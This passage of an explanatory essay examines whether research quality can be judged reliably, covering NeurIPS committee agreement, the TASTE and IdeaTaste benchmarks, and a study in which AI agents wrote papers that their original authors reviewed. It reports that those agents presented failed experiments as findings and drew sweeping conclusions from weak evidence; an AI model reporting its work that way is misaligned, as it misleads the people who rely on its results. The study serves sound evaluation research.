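The committees agree on 770 papers, or 77%, but most of these are papers that both reject. Of the 250 papers that the first committee accepts, the second rejects 115, or 46%. If each committee picked 250 papers at random, they would agree on about 62.5% of all the papers, so the reviewers did better than chance, but by less than the 77% figure suggests.

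Agreement is also weak evidence that the decisions were right. Suppose that every paper has a correct decision and that the two committees are equally accurate. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they make mistakes independently, 77% agreement means that each is right about 87% of the time. But the same 77% is possible if both are wrong every time they agree, in which case each is right on only 11.5% of papers. That is implausible, but ruling it out requires evidence besides their agreement, such as whether other researchers could reproduce the results.

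Accepting a paper doesn't establish that its claims are true. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine the main arguments but not to verify every line. The experiments therefore show that 12 hours is enough to predict, somewhat better than chance, what another committee will think. Leike claimed only that the principle seems to hold for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

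### Choosing between research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models can judge safety research before anyone has done it. This task has no answer key, so they used the preferences of experienced researchers instead. They recruited ten safety researchers to score 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in response to 45 research questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

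At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than if they had tossed coins. Discussion didn't raise the overall rate. What helped was to count only the revised judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence, and these matched the views of researchers outside the pair 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then required a gap of at least two points between the scores, which raised agreement further. They ended up with 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimate that another researcher would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. (A more usual method gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.)

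These 92 pairs are therefore the clearest cases. After discussion, researchers were strongly confident in only 65 of their 353 comparisons between proposals for the same question. On the rest, one researcher's preference didn't predict another's. Some of those proposals may still have been much better than others, but a supervisor couldn't have identified them by asking another expert.

The recorded discussions give some idea of why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time would fix such problems. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how widely a technique would work, and experiments could settle many of those. But in 21% the researchers weighted or combined importance, novelty and practicality differently, and no experiment can determine which weights are correct.

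The human scorers had only about six minutes per proposal, as they scored the proposals for five questions in 90 minutes before an hour of discussion. One reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. That is a fair criticism if the benchmark is meant to measure how well experts can judge research, but it matters less if the aim is to imitate the quick judgements that researchers make every day.

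The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, but only 48% when it spent little effort on reasoning. The other models all scored close to the 50% that guessing would give. Baig and colleagues point out that these included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of work as agents.

With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. A low score could mean that a model judges badly, or that its judgement differs from the researchers' and is better. The second explanation isn't very likely for these models, because swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. But the benchmark can't reward a model for being right when the researchers are wrong.

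One of Fable 5's faults was applying the wrong standard. It matched the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have been wrong on most of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18, the models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions had told them not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points.

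*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses later publications as a partial answer key. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared the more than 90,000 proposals they wrote with papers people published in the same fields in 2026. The proposals covered the same topics and methods as the papers but rarely contained the same concrete plans. When experts compared the two without knowing which was which, the AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

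So the experts weren't taken in by good presentation. They gave their lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, and *IdeaTaste* treats this as a sign that the ideas were weak and not missed opportunities. That may well be true of most of them, but an idea that a whole field has overlooked would probably also look unpromising to experts in that field, so somebody would have to try the ideas to find out which explanation is right.

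### Judges who had already done the research

Kirgis and colleagues asked people who knew the subject unusually well to judge finished research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, one about the personas of language models and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. An AI agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question, plus computing time for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

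The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents completed all the engineering, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they abandoned those ideas after small, weak experiments and presented the failures as findings. One agent tested a few signals inside a model, found nothing, and concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways. Newer models may do better, and two papers are a small sample.

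The agents also had AI reviewers, which noticed many of the faults that the authors later complained about. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues see this as a sign that AI systems can judge research better than they can do it, which would support Leike's principle. But they point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. In the terms of interactive proofs, the test gave some evidence of soundness but none of completeness.

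The AI reviewers were also poor at saying which faults mattered most. They noted that an agent had picked its examples by hand, but listed this among many minor complaints, whereas the human reviewers thought it was a very serious fault. An agent that treated all the complaints as equally important could fix most of them and still have a worthless paper.

The human reviewers had spent months on the same questions and produced their own answers before they read the agents' papers. They knew which approaches were promising, what earlier researchers had done, and what a good answer might look like. Kirgis and colleagues chose them because this background made their verdicts more trustworthy, and doubt that an ordinary reviewer with a few hours and no stake in the question could always establish whether an AI system's finding is correct, new and useful.
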